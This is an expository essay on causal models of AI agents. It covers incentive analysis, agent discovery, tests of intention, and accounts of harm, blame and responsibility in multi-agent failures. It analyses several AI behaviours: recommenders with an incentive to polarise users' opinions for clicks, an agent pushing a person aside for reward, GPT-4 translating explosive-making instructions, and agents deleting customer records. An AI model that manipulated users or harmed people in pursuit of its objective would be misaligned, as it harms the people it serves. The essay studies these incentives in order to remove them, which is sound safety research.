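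*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) adds equations to the diagram and calls the result a *structural causal influence model*. Every chance node and utility node has an equation, which may include its own random input. The decision node starts without one, and the arrows into it show what the agent observes. Once the agent adopts a *policy*, a rule that turns these observations into a decision, the policy serves as the missing equation. We then have an ordinary structural equation model on which we can intervene as before. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. The definitions below apply to models with a single decision.

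One of their examples is a system that recommends posts to a user and tries to maximise clicks. Here is a version small enough to solve by hand. Let D be 1 if the system shows a polarising post and 0 if it shows a neutral one, let O be 1 if the user's opinion becomes polarised, and let U be the number of clicks:

- O := D
- U := 2O + (1 − D)

A neutral post attracts one more click than a polarising post, but a polarised user clicks two more times than a moderate one. The table includes combinations that occur only under an intervention on O.

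| Post | Opinion | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (D = 0) | Moderate (O = 0) | 1 |
| Polarising (D = 1) | Polarised (O = 1) | 2 |
| Polarising (D = 1) | Moderate (O = 0), by intervention | 0 |
| Neutral (D = 0) | Polarised (O = 1), by intervention | 3 |

Switching from the neutral post to the polarising one raises clicks by 1 overall, from 1 to 2. With the opinion held at 0, the switch lowers clicks by 1, from 1 to 0. If only the opinion responds to the switch, while the clicks equation still contains the neutral post, clicks rise by 2, from 1 to 3. The optimal policy is to show the polarising post.

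Suppose the system does so. The two clicks then depend on the post by both of Gallow's tests, but in opposite directions. A neutral post would have raised clicks to 3 locally, with O held at its actual value of 1, but lowered them to 1 globally. The main papers on these diagrams use the terms total effects, path-specific effects and nested counterfactuals, not "local" and "global" dependence, so the match with Gallow's tests is a comparison and not part of their theory.

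### Which node is the decision?

Whoever draws a causal influence diagram has to know already which part of the system is the agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to find out. Roughly, it counts a system as an agent if the system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers reacted differently to prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so the rock is not an agent.

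To test for this, they give each ordinary variable a *mechanism variable*, whose value determines how the ordinary variable responds to its parents. The mechanism variable for a decision is the agent's decision rule. We can then intervene on how a variable responds to its parents as well as on its value, and one mechanism variable can depend on another.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It tries to go left or right, but there is ice, so it goes the way it intended only 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left the rest. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it heads left, its chance is 0.3. If we put the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time instead, the chances are reversed, and a mouse that has learned about the change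 heads left.

Kenton and colleagues' procedure tests for an arrow from one variable to another by intervening on every variable except the possible effect, varying the possible cause and holding the rest fixed. There is an arrow if varying the cause changes the effect's distribution under at least one setting of the fixed variables. Like the local test, this cuts off indirect routes. But the local test fixes the other variables only at their actual values, so it finds what depended on what on one occasion, whereas this procedure tries every setting and so finds a variable's parents. In the mouse example, it finds arrows to the decision rule from the mechanisms for the cheese and the ice.

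A further test separates what the mouse seeks for its own sake from what is only useful to it, by cutting off a variable's effects and checking whether the mouse still adapts. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to changes in the ice. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model to cut off, so the mouse would still adapt to the cheese's location. If the mouse's decision had no effects, it would stop adapting to the cheese's location too. Kenton and colleagues therefore classify getting the cheese as the utility and the choice of direction as the decision.

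The mouse's behaviour depends on when we move the cheese. If we move it for a single run after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse still heads right and gets the cheese 30 per cent of the time. If we move it for every run, the mouse learns to head left and gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time. This contrast resembles the one between Gallow's tests. Here the decision rule is the variable that we either hold fixed or allow to respond.

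The definition has an odd consequence for simple devices. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. In the same way, Kenton and colleagues count the training process of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but not, in general, the fixed policy that comes out of it. (Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour.)

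The procedure provably recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. One is that every agent chooses optimally after any change to the mechanisms. Another is that only decisions have mechanisms that respond to other mechanisms in the way the mouse's rule responds to the cheese, which excludes one kind of false positive by assumption. When a human and a robot share a single utility, one of the assumptions fails and the procedure merges them into one agent.

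The result also depends on which variables we include. If we leave out a decision but keep its children, the procedure labels the children as decisions. Kenton and colleagues accept this and say that "decision" and "utility" mean something only relative to a choice of variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the procedure identifies an agent in the mouse model with mechanism variables and none in the model without them, although the two are essentially the same causal model. The paper's alternative uses ordinary causal models and gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes or no. The original procedure's differing results are defensible, however, because Kenton and colleagues define agents by how they would adapt to a different world, and the model without mechanism variables doesn't specify how the mouse would adapt.

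### What would an optimal agent respond to?

Given a diagram, we can ask which changes in the world would alter the decision. Everitt and colleagues say that a policy *responds* to a variable if some intervention on it would change the decision for some values of the random inputs. There is a *response incentive* on the variable if every optimal policy responds to it. This is close to a test of global dependence with the decision as the effect, since a change in the variable propagates through all the equations, including the policy. But it covers all possible values of the random inputs, not only the actual ones.

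Suppose a university uses a system to predict applicants' grades. The system observes each applicant's gender and high school. In this imagined population, race influences which high school people attend, the school influences their education and their grades, and gender influences neither. To see whether the diagram allows a response incentive on a variable:

1. Remove the arrow into the decision from any observation that tells the agent nothing more about its utility, given the decision and the other observations.
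2. Look for a path of arrows from the variable to the decision in the graph that remains.

The arrow from gender is removed because gender does not help predict grades. The path from race through high school to the prediction remains. There can therefore be a response incentive on race but not on gender, even though the system never observes anyone's race.

Everitt and colleagues connect this with *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that a decision about someone would have been the same if their race or another sensitive attribute had been different. They prove that every optimal policy violates this requirement if and only if there is a response incentive on the attribute. If the system can't observe the high school, the incentive disappears. Access to race would then give the system useful information, whereas before, race added nothing to what the school revealed.

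A response incentive can also be desirable. A system should respond to its shutdown button, and a recommender should respond to what its users are interested in.

### What would it gain by controlling?

The recommender's designers want it to show posts that suit the user's opinions, but not to change those opinions to get more clicks. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, expected utility would change when X is set to the value it would have had under another decision, while the actual decision keeps all its other effects.

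In the small model, the optimal post is polarising and gets 2 clicks. If the opinion took the value it would have had after a neutral post, but the clicks equation still contained the polarising post, clicks would fall to 0. So there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. This test changes O while holding D fixed, the reverse of the local test. Everitt and colleagues note that it measures Pearl's natural indirect effect, the part of the decision's influence that runs through X.

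Under their graphical criterion, a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility node. Even with such a path, only some of the equations that fit the diagram produce the incentive. Suppose an agent has to send the clerk through either the east or the west door, and its utility is 1 if the bill reaches the governor. The door lies on a path from the decision to the utility, because the bill would not arrive if the clerk used neither door. But the bill arrives whichever door the agent picks, so the agent has no incentive to control which door the clerk uses.

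In earlier work, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues asked only whether an agent would benefit from being able to set a variable to any value. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises that definition because it counts events the agent could never bring about. For example, a recommender might benefit if its users had held different opinions before they saw a post, but it cannot change those earlier opinions by choosing a post. The newer definition considers only values that X could take as a result of the decision.

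To remove the incentive, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender not for actual clicks but for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts. The influenced opinion is then no longer on a path to the utility. In our example, a model of the original, moderate user predicts 1 click for the neutral post and 0 for the polarising one, so the system shows the neutral post.

Kenton and colleagues object that the diagram doesn't show where the predictions come from. If the user model learned from past clicks, it learned from people whose opinions the posts had already changed. It would predict 2 clicks for a polarising post and 1 for a neutral one, and the system would go back to polarising posts. Adding mechanism variables shows that the way opinions react to posts influences the predictions, which influence the policy. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the model must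 predict what the original user would click on, but their diagram looks the same whether or not it does. Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust an analysis based on the ordinary diagram only when no mechanism apart from a decision rule depends on another mechanism.

A diagram can also mislead by leaving out an agent. In an *actor-critic* system, an actor chooses actions using reward predictions learned by a critic. The actor and the critic together try to influence the environment, but if we draw only the critic as an agent, the system seems to have no incentive to do so, because the state of the environment lies on no path from the critic's prediction to its utility. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds both agents, but an instrumental control incentive is defined only for diagrams with one agent. A coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent reveals the incentive.

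### Ignoring one path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the idea behind the user model. They call part of an environment *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. They don't try to write down which beliefs are desirable. They train the agent on the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part:

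1. Choose a default action.
2. Work out what values the delicate variables would have after that action.
3. For each available action, calculate the utility with the delicate variables at those values.
4. Choose the action with the highest result.

If the neutral post is the default, the opinion stays at 0 in the calculation. The neutral post then scores 1 and the polarising post scores 0, so the system shows the neutral one. When the agent actually takes the default action, the opinion keeps its actual value, so the calculation is the same as in the local test.

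The default can change which post the system chooses. It doesn't in our example, because the neutral post still wins by 3 to 2 when the opinion is held at 1. But suppose the user clicks once if the post matches their opinion and doesn't click otherwise. The system then chooses the neutral post if the default is neutral and the polarising post if the default is polarising. Anyone who uses this method therefore has to decide which default is acceptable.

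One of Farquhar and colleagues' tests shows that an agent trained in this way isn't trying to keep the delicate variables constant. In the test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent with the new objective goes the long way, because in its calculation the person stays on the path whatever it does. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this second agent takes the short way.

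The method also does not guarantee that the delicate variables stay as they were. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. Three versions of the method slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and predictions were about as accurate. But preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. Removing the incentive is enough for safety only if the delicate part of the environment is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability seems hard to prove.

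### Can an experiment check the result?

When people react differently to the same post, the calculation has the same problem as the natural direct effect in Pearl's aspirin example. We would need to know how often someone would click on a polarising post if they had the opinion that a neutral post would have left them with. Robins and Richardson (2010) show in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* that, without further assumptions, no randomised experiment on the original variables measures this quantity.

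We can see why by comparing two imaginary populations, each made up of two groups of equal size. In both, everyone is polarised after seeing a polarising post, and nobody clicks on a neutral post. The table gives the remaining details.

| Group | Opinion after a neutral post | Clicks on a polarising post with opinion set to 0 | Clicks on a polarising post with opinion set to 1 | Clicks on a polarising post with the opinion a neutral post would leave |
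|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A, first half | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Population A, second half | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Population B, first half | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Population B, second half | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If we assign posts at random, or both posts and opinions, populations A and B give the same results. After a neutral post, half the people are polarised and nobody clicks. After a polarising post, half the people click, whether we leave their opinions alone or set them to 0 or 1. But the quantity in the last column is 1 for everyone in A and 0 for everyone in B.

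Pearl's models avoid this uncertainty through the assumption that the random inputs to different equations are independent. Under that assumption, we could not use a person's opinion after a neutral post to predict how they would respond to a polarising post with their opinion fixed. We would then calculate an average of one half, which is wrong for both populations, and no experiment on these variables would reveal the error.

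Pearl replied by describing a realistic case in which a randomised trial does measure the quantity. Robins and Richardson explain that his case tacitly adds variables to the graph, and that the trial intervenes on those. For the recommender, we could split each post into a headline and a text. If only the headline affects clicks directly and only the text affects opinions, we can get the answer from an ordinary experiment by showing people a polarising headline with a neutral text and counting the clicks. But if the headline also changes opinions, the experiment measures something else. Robins and Richardson recommend looking for such an intervention, partly because looking for one shows when it would be "quite a stretch".

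They also point out that demanding an experiment for every causal claim is less simple than it sounds. Many experiments would be unethical or impossible, and those we can run rest on untested assumptions, for example that the intervention changes only its target.

Farquhar and colleagues admit that experiments can't identify the effects they use, except over a single time step. Even the single-step case relies on independent random inputs, which their models assume. They offer two replies. First, in a simulation, the designer can make the necessary assumptions true and calculate what would have happened. Second, even an inaccurate estimate of the delicate variables removes the agent's incentive to control them, provided the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action. I find the second reply stronger, because its safety claim doesn't require an accurate estimate. It doesn't show that the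 agent will choose well, since an inaccurate estimate can lead it to a poor action.

### What does the agent intend?

An agent can have an incentive to control something without intending to bring it about. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as intending an outcome if some alternative action would have been just as good, given a guarantee that it would lead to the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he wouldn't have started the fire if the money had been coming anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still have started the fire if the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway.

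The full definition compares policies, allows for several outcomes that only together give the agent a sufficient reason, and requires that none of them be unnecessary. For the recommender, we hold the opinion at 1, the value it has after the polarising post, and put the neutral post into the clicks equation. This gives 3 clicks, at least as good as the actual 2, so the system intends to polarise the user. The calculation is the same as in the local test, but we also ask whether the agent would do at least as well.

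Ward and colleagues prove that intention and instrumental control incentives have the same graphical criterion, but the two can differ in a particular model. Let U := (1 − D) × (1 + O), with O := D as before. The neutral post gets 1 click and the polarising post gets none, so the optimal system shows the neutral post. The system still has an instrumental control incentive on the opinion, because a polarised user would click on the neutral post twice. But it doesn't intend to keep the user moderate. Even if a moderate opinion were guaranteed, the polarising post would get no clicks, so the guarantee gives the system no reason to switch.

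They also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome, on Halpern's definition, in the agent's own model of the world. The proof further shows that the outcome globally depends on the decision in that model, because there is another decision after which the outcome would not have occurred.

Preemption is therefore a problem for this definition too. Suppose the first assassin knows that the second will shoot if she doesn't, and that she fires because she will be paid for firing the fatal bullet. The dictator dies whatever she does. By this definition, she intends to fire the bullet but doesn't intentionally cause his death. If she had never heard of the second assassin and wanted the dictator dead, the same shot would count as intentional killing. One defense is that his death gives her no reason to fire if it will happen anyway.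 But most people would say that she killed him intentionally in both cases, and a theory of blame that relied on the definition would have to explain the difference.

We can rarely inspect an AI system's model of the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their test for intention. We fix an outcome and see whether the system changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the system is optimal under every intervention and changes policy only for a strict gain. In the video game CoinRun, one trained agent kept running to the end of the level when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course.

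They also tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user asked about taking aspirin for a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 answered the aspirin question. Under the test, this change means GPT-4 had intended to get help to the user.

Another result shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, but it more likely refused because the extra sentence made the request look more suspicious. Adding a sentence to a prompt may change much more than the one outcome we want to fix, and if so, it is not an intervention on that outcome.

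More recent work has extended these models. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes decision processes by building on structural causal influence models and on games in which several agents have their own decisions and utilities. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) instead gives the agent's choices equations from the start. An agent's preferences determine what kind of place it wants to visit, its beliefs about which places are closed help determine its goal, and the goal determines its path. A learned model then infers the preferences and beliefs from the path. This can be difficult because someone who walks past a café may dislike coffee or may think the café is closed. The model learns from a simulator that supplies the true mental states, and the paper doesn't claim that behaviour alone would reveal them.

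## What difference does it make to blame and harm?

A backup can make it hard to say what an agent has done to someone, even when the agent's intentions are plain. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe a case in which Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and Eve would have robbed him a moment later if Alice hadn't. Let A be 1 if Eve is ready to rob Bob, C be 1 if Alice robs him, B be 1 if Eve robs him, and E be 1 if he loses the clubs:

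- B := A and not C
- E := B or C

This case has the same equations and actual values as Tammy's and Sammy's votes, so Bob's loss depends locally but not globally on what Alice did. Alice can truthfully say that Bob would be no better off without her, even though she took his clubs.

### Harm as a comparison

Richens and colleagues begin with the *counterfactual comparative account*, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They measure the harm in an actual case as follows:

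1. Choose a default action to compare with what the agent did.
2. Given what actually happened, work out what the outcome would have been after the default action.
3. Subtract the actual utility from the utility of that outcome, and count a negative result as 0.
4. If the facts leave several such outcomes possible, average the results, weighted by probability.

Suppose Bob's utility is 1 with his clubs and 0 without them, and the default is that Alice doesn't rob him. Under that default, Eve robs him instead, so the harm is 0 − 0 = 0. Richens and colleagues call this the *total harm*. They also define a *direct harm*, which here leaves out the path through Eve. Eve still does nothing, so Bob keeps his clubs and the harm is 1 − 0 = 1. In this example, the total and direct harms are the global and local tests, respectively, with a utility attached to the outcome.

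Richens and colleagues think neither the direct harm nor the total harm is the real harm, and they use two cases to explain why. In one, Alice steals $1 of Bob's $2, which prevents Eve from stealing both. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots Bob to spare him the pain. The same equations describe both cases, and in both Bob ends up better off than Eve would have left him. Yet it seems that the robbery harmed him and the shot didn't. Richens and colleagues use the direct harm for the robbery, because we want to know what Alice did to Bob regardless of Eve. They use the total harm for the shot, because Alice fired only to prevent what Eve would have done.

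### Choosing between actions

Someone choosing an action usually needs the global comparison. A guard who can stop Alice but not Eve won't save Bob's clubs by stopping Alice. A doctor likewise wants to know how patients will do once everything has responded to the treatment, but may also care how many the treatment makes worse off.

In an example from Richens and colleagues, half the patients with a disease recover without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction.

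| Treatment | Recover | Recover only because of the treatment | Die only because of the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | – | – |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

Each treatment raises the recovery rate by 30 percentage points, which is the benefit minus the harm, so a trial that compared recovery rates would find no difference between the treatments. The last two figures for Treatment 2 are based on the assumption that the allergy is equally common among patients who would and wouldn't recover untreated, which such a trial couldn't test. If only patients who would have died untreated were allergic, the treatment would harm nobody. If only patients who would have recovered untreated were allergic, it would harm 20 per cent of all patients.

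To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract the harm, multiplied by a weight λ, from the agent's utility. They tried this on a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, fitted to a meta-analysis of randomised trials. The model predicts how much a daily dose reduces symptoms, and they measured harm against a dose of zero. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day with λ at 0 and 17.3 mg with λ at 100. Accepting a 2 per cent smaller average improvement cut the expected harm by 90 per cent, and accepting a 0.2 per cent smaller one cut it by half. These numbers are calculations from the model and were not tested on patients. They also leave out side effects, because utility included only the reduction in symptoms.

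Avoiding risk is a poor substitute for avoiding harm. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an $80 investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can scale the investment up or down, make a trade that adds $10 to the return whatever happens, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, however strong the penalty, because the trade leaves the variance unchanged. An assistant with a large enough penalty on harm does make it, because the client would have faced that variance anyway.

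### Harm as actual causation

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, argue that the comparative account fails when there is a backup for the same reason that the but-for test does. They therefore build their definition on a version of Halpern's 2015 definition of causation that names the contrasts. An event harms a person if:

1. The outcome is worse for the person than a *default utility*.
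2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is *strict* if, in addition, the person would have been no worse off had the alternative happened and everything else responded.

If Bob's default is to keep his clubs, losing them meets the first condition. Alice's theft meets the second, because he keeps them if we change her action and hold Eve's at its actual value. The harm is also strict, since Eve was waiting to take the clubs and Bob would have been no worse off if Alice had held back. This matches how we treat thieves. Bob goes to Alice to get his clubs back, and she can't defend the theft by saying that Eve would have taken them.

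The default utility separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. A customer who leaves no tip makes a waiter worse off than he could have been. Beckers and colleagues think this harms him in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. The equations are the same in both places, but the default differs. Beckers and colleagues think it is an advantage that their account lets people disagree about defaults, because people do disagree about harm in this way.

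The tests give opposite results in their example of a self-driving car. The car detects a stationary vehicle that it will hit in 8 seconds, but its driver would need 10 seconds to take over. It steers into a safety fence, and the driver is slightly hurt. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he is slightly hurt and 0 if he is badly hurt. Without the steering, the car would have hit the vehicle, so the steering raised his utility from 0 to 0.5. But if we hold fixed that the car doesn't hit the vehicle, and remove the crash into the fence, his utility is 1. On this definition the car harmed him but didn't strictly harm him, so the manufacturer can admit the harm and argue that it was justified. The driver may answer that he would have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding that option to the model makes the harm strict.

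The same definition classes both the $1 robbery and the mercy killing as harm but not strict harm, unless we choose different default utilities for them. So both theories need something besides the equations to tell those cases apart. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which paths to count gives a modeller too much freedom. Richens and colleagues reply that the choice is part of the question, as it is when a researcher asks for a direct or a total effect. This reply is fair if we have already decided what we want to know. Richens and colleagues accept that someone who asks only whether Alice harmed Bob gets no single answer.

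### Causes that don't seem to harm

Richens and colleagues also argue that causing a bad outcome isn't enough for harm. In their example, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier is shot dead. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter doesn't fire, a rescue attempt would have saved the soldier, so the officer's decision is a cause of the death on Halpern's definition. If causing a bad outcome were enough for harm, his decision would count as harm even though neither of his choices would have saved the soldier.

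The local test avoids this result on their equations, in which the soldier lives only if the officer tries to rescue him and nobody fires. If we hold the second sharpshooter's shot fixed, the soldier dies whatever the officer does. But the shot also fails the local test, since the soldier would have drowned without it. If we add a variable for drowning and hold it at its actual value, the death does locally depend on the shot, and a chain of local dependence runs from the officer's decision through the shot to the death. Gallow could break the chain by calling the officer's staying put a default, but that is harder to say of an officer with a duty to help.

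Default utilities cause a different problem. Suppose Alice steals $50 from Bob, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him $50. Bob has what he started with, so if that is the default, Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that the theft didn't harm him. The direct harm is still $50, because direct harm excludes the path through Eve's gift.

Some philosophers would avoid these disputes by leaving causation out of their accounts. Ben Bradley calls harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wants to replace it with better-behaved notions. Matthew Hanser keeps the notion but defines suffering harm as losing some quantity of a basic good. Bob's loss is then a harm whatever Eve would have done. Richens and colleagues object that such an account can't attribute the harm to anyone, and would treat losses from an assistant's bad trades like losses from a fall in the market. Attribution matters if we want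 to punish a thief or train an assistant, but an insurer that only has to decide whether Bob lost his clubs could use Hanser's definition.

### Blame before the act

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, treat moral responsibility as a combination of causation, intention and blameworthiness. Causation concerns what happened, whereas blameworthiness concerns what one could have expected before the act. To calculate how blameworthy an action is for an outcome:

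1. Take the probability of the outcome given the action, and subtract its probability given an alternative. Count a negative result as 0.
2. If the alternative would have cost the agent more, multiply by (N − the extra cost) / N, where N is larger than the cost of any alternative.
3. Do this for every alternative and take the largest result.

The larger N is, the less an agent is excused by the sacrifice that doing better would require. We don't much blame someone for failing to give up his own life to save another person, because the sacrifice is so great.

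Suppose that Eve would have robbed Bob with probability p if Alice had not, and that Alice would have lost nothing by holding back. Alice's theft makes Bob's loss certain, so her blameworthiness is 1 − p. It is 1 if there is no Eve, 0.1 if Eve is 90 per cent likely to act, and 0 if Eve is certain to act. This amounts to applying the global test to each possible situation and averaging the results.

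Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a story based on one by Harry Frankfurt, in which Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, Black would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith. They accept that if Black was certain to succeed, Jones's degree of blameworthiness for the death is zero, though he caused it and intended it. They note that such certainty is rare, and that any chance of Black's failing would leave Jones with some blame. But if Black was very likely to succeed, Jones would still have almost none. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to condemn Jones on the grounds that he caused the death and intended it.

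The probabilities needn't be the agent's own. If a doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warnings, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the probabilities that the doctor would have had after reading them.

Blameworthiness in this sense doesn't require causation. A failed robbery is as blameworthy as a successful one if both had the same chance of success. Experiments by Fiery Cushman suggest that how wrong an act seems depends largely on the agent's state of mind, while how much punishment it seems to deserve also depends on what the agent caused.

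Groups are a problem for the definition. Suppose many fishermen overfish, each with good reason to think that the others will do the same. None of them could save the stocks alone, so each has low blameworthiness, although the group's degree of blameworthiness is close to 1. To divide the blame, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest a measure that Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004. An agent's responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of changes needed before that agent's action would decide the outcome. In a 6–5 vote, each winning voter has responsibility 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would first have to change sides, so each voter has responsibility 1/6.

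### Agents who respond to each other

In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study agents who act over time with incomplete information. They criticize both the but-for test and the Halpern-Pearl definition.

One argument against the but-for test involves an assassin who poisons a victim's water and would have poisoned it later if it had still been clean. Saving the victim requires changing what the assassin did at both times. The early poisoning and the later inaction therefore form a joint but-for cause, but it is odd to list the inaction among the causes of a poisoning.

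Triantafyllou and colleagues give an example against the Halpern-Pearl definition that also counts against the local test. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. An assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, and the victim dies from the wine. If we hold fixed that the poison is in the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim, so the death locally depends on the bodyguard's choice. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead. Triantafyllou and colleagues think only the assassin's action was a cause.

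If the local test tells us who did it, we seem to have to say that the bodyguard did, just as Alice did. Gallow's 2021 theory can separate them, because robbing someone departs from a default, while neither drink is more of a default place for an antidote than the other. Triantafyllou and colleagues use the agents' information instead:

1. Find a smallest group of actions that we could change to get a different outcome.
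2. For each action in the group, check whether its agent would have had the same information after the changes.
3. Count the actions taken on the same information as the cause, and treat the others as background conditions.

In the case of Bob's clubs, the group is Alice's theft and Eve's inaction. Alice moves first, so her information is the same. If Alice hadn't stolen the clubs, Eve would see that Bob still had them, so Eve's inaction is only a condition. In the bodyguard's case, changing the assassin's choice of drink is enough to save the victim, so the bodyguard's choice isn't part of the group.

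They define an agent's responsibility for a single cause as the number of the agent's actions in the cause divided by the total number of actions in the cause and its conditions, excluding conditions that are the agent's own actions. Alice's responsibility is 1/2 because the condition is Eve's action. The assassin with two chances has responsibility 1 because the condition is his own action. Under their version of Chockler and Halpern's measure, his responsibility would be only 1/2, and he could have reduced it further by planning more attempts.

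Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the definitions using a card game for two teams of two. In each round the players see a prize card, each plays a card, and the team with the higher total takes the prize. One team followed fixed rules and the other chose partly at random. For each deck size from four to eight cards, they analysed 50 games that the rule-following team failed to win. In most of the six-card games, where that team takes 12 actions, a cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition included at least two actions that their principle treats as conditions, and a cause under the but-for definition included at least three. Correcting the causes changed the agents' responsibility by as much as 50 to 112 per cent in total, depending on the measure.

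Those percentages are the largest changes in any game, not averages. The mistakes are judged against principles that Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed themselves, so the experiment shows that the choice of definition matters but not which definition is right. The experiment assumed full knowledge of every agent's rule and every random event, and relied on an exhaustive search. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) replaces the exhaustive search with one that samples promising sequences of actions.

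### When AI agents fail together

Developers face the same question when a group of AI agents fails at a task. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Zhang and colleagues in which a language model reads the record of a failed run and names the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The test is global if later agents can respond to the correction. Suppose one agent deletes a customer's records, and another would have deleted them if they had still been there. Correcting the deletion wouldn't have saved the records, so the run has no decisive error.

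*DCFA* (2026) allows for failures that no single correction would repair, and chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. This helps when several errors each cause part of the damage, but with the deleted records, no single correction reduces the failure at all. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that several attributions of the same failure can be valid. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), sometimes no decisive step exists because the harm emerged from many individually reasonable actions, and then we can attribute it only to the agents together. With the deleted records, however, one agent did the deleting, and the local test identifies that agent.

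*AUDITA* (2026) takes account of duties as well as causes, so an agent that broke no duty isn't culpable. In tests on agents solving mathematics problems, with deliberately inserted faults, the error in assigning responsibility was 0.408 using causation alone and 0.170 with duties included. A language model acting as judge had an error of 0.589. But the correct answers came from a version of Chockler and Halpern's measure that already includes duties. A method without them was bound to do worse, so we can't use the result to decide whether blame should depend on duty.

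*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that weigh the responsibility they may incur against the rewards they expect. The choice of test can affect what such agents do. If Alice is responsible only when Bob would otherwise have kept his clubs, she has no reason to leave the clubs alone once she knows about Eve. If she is responsible for taking them regardless of what Eve would have done, both she and Eve have a reason to leave them alone, and Bob keeps his clubs if that reason is strong enough for both.
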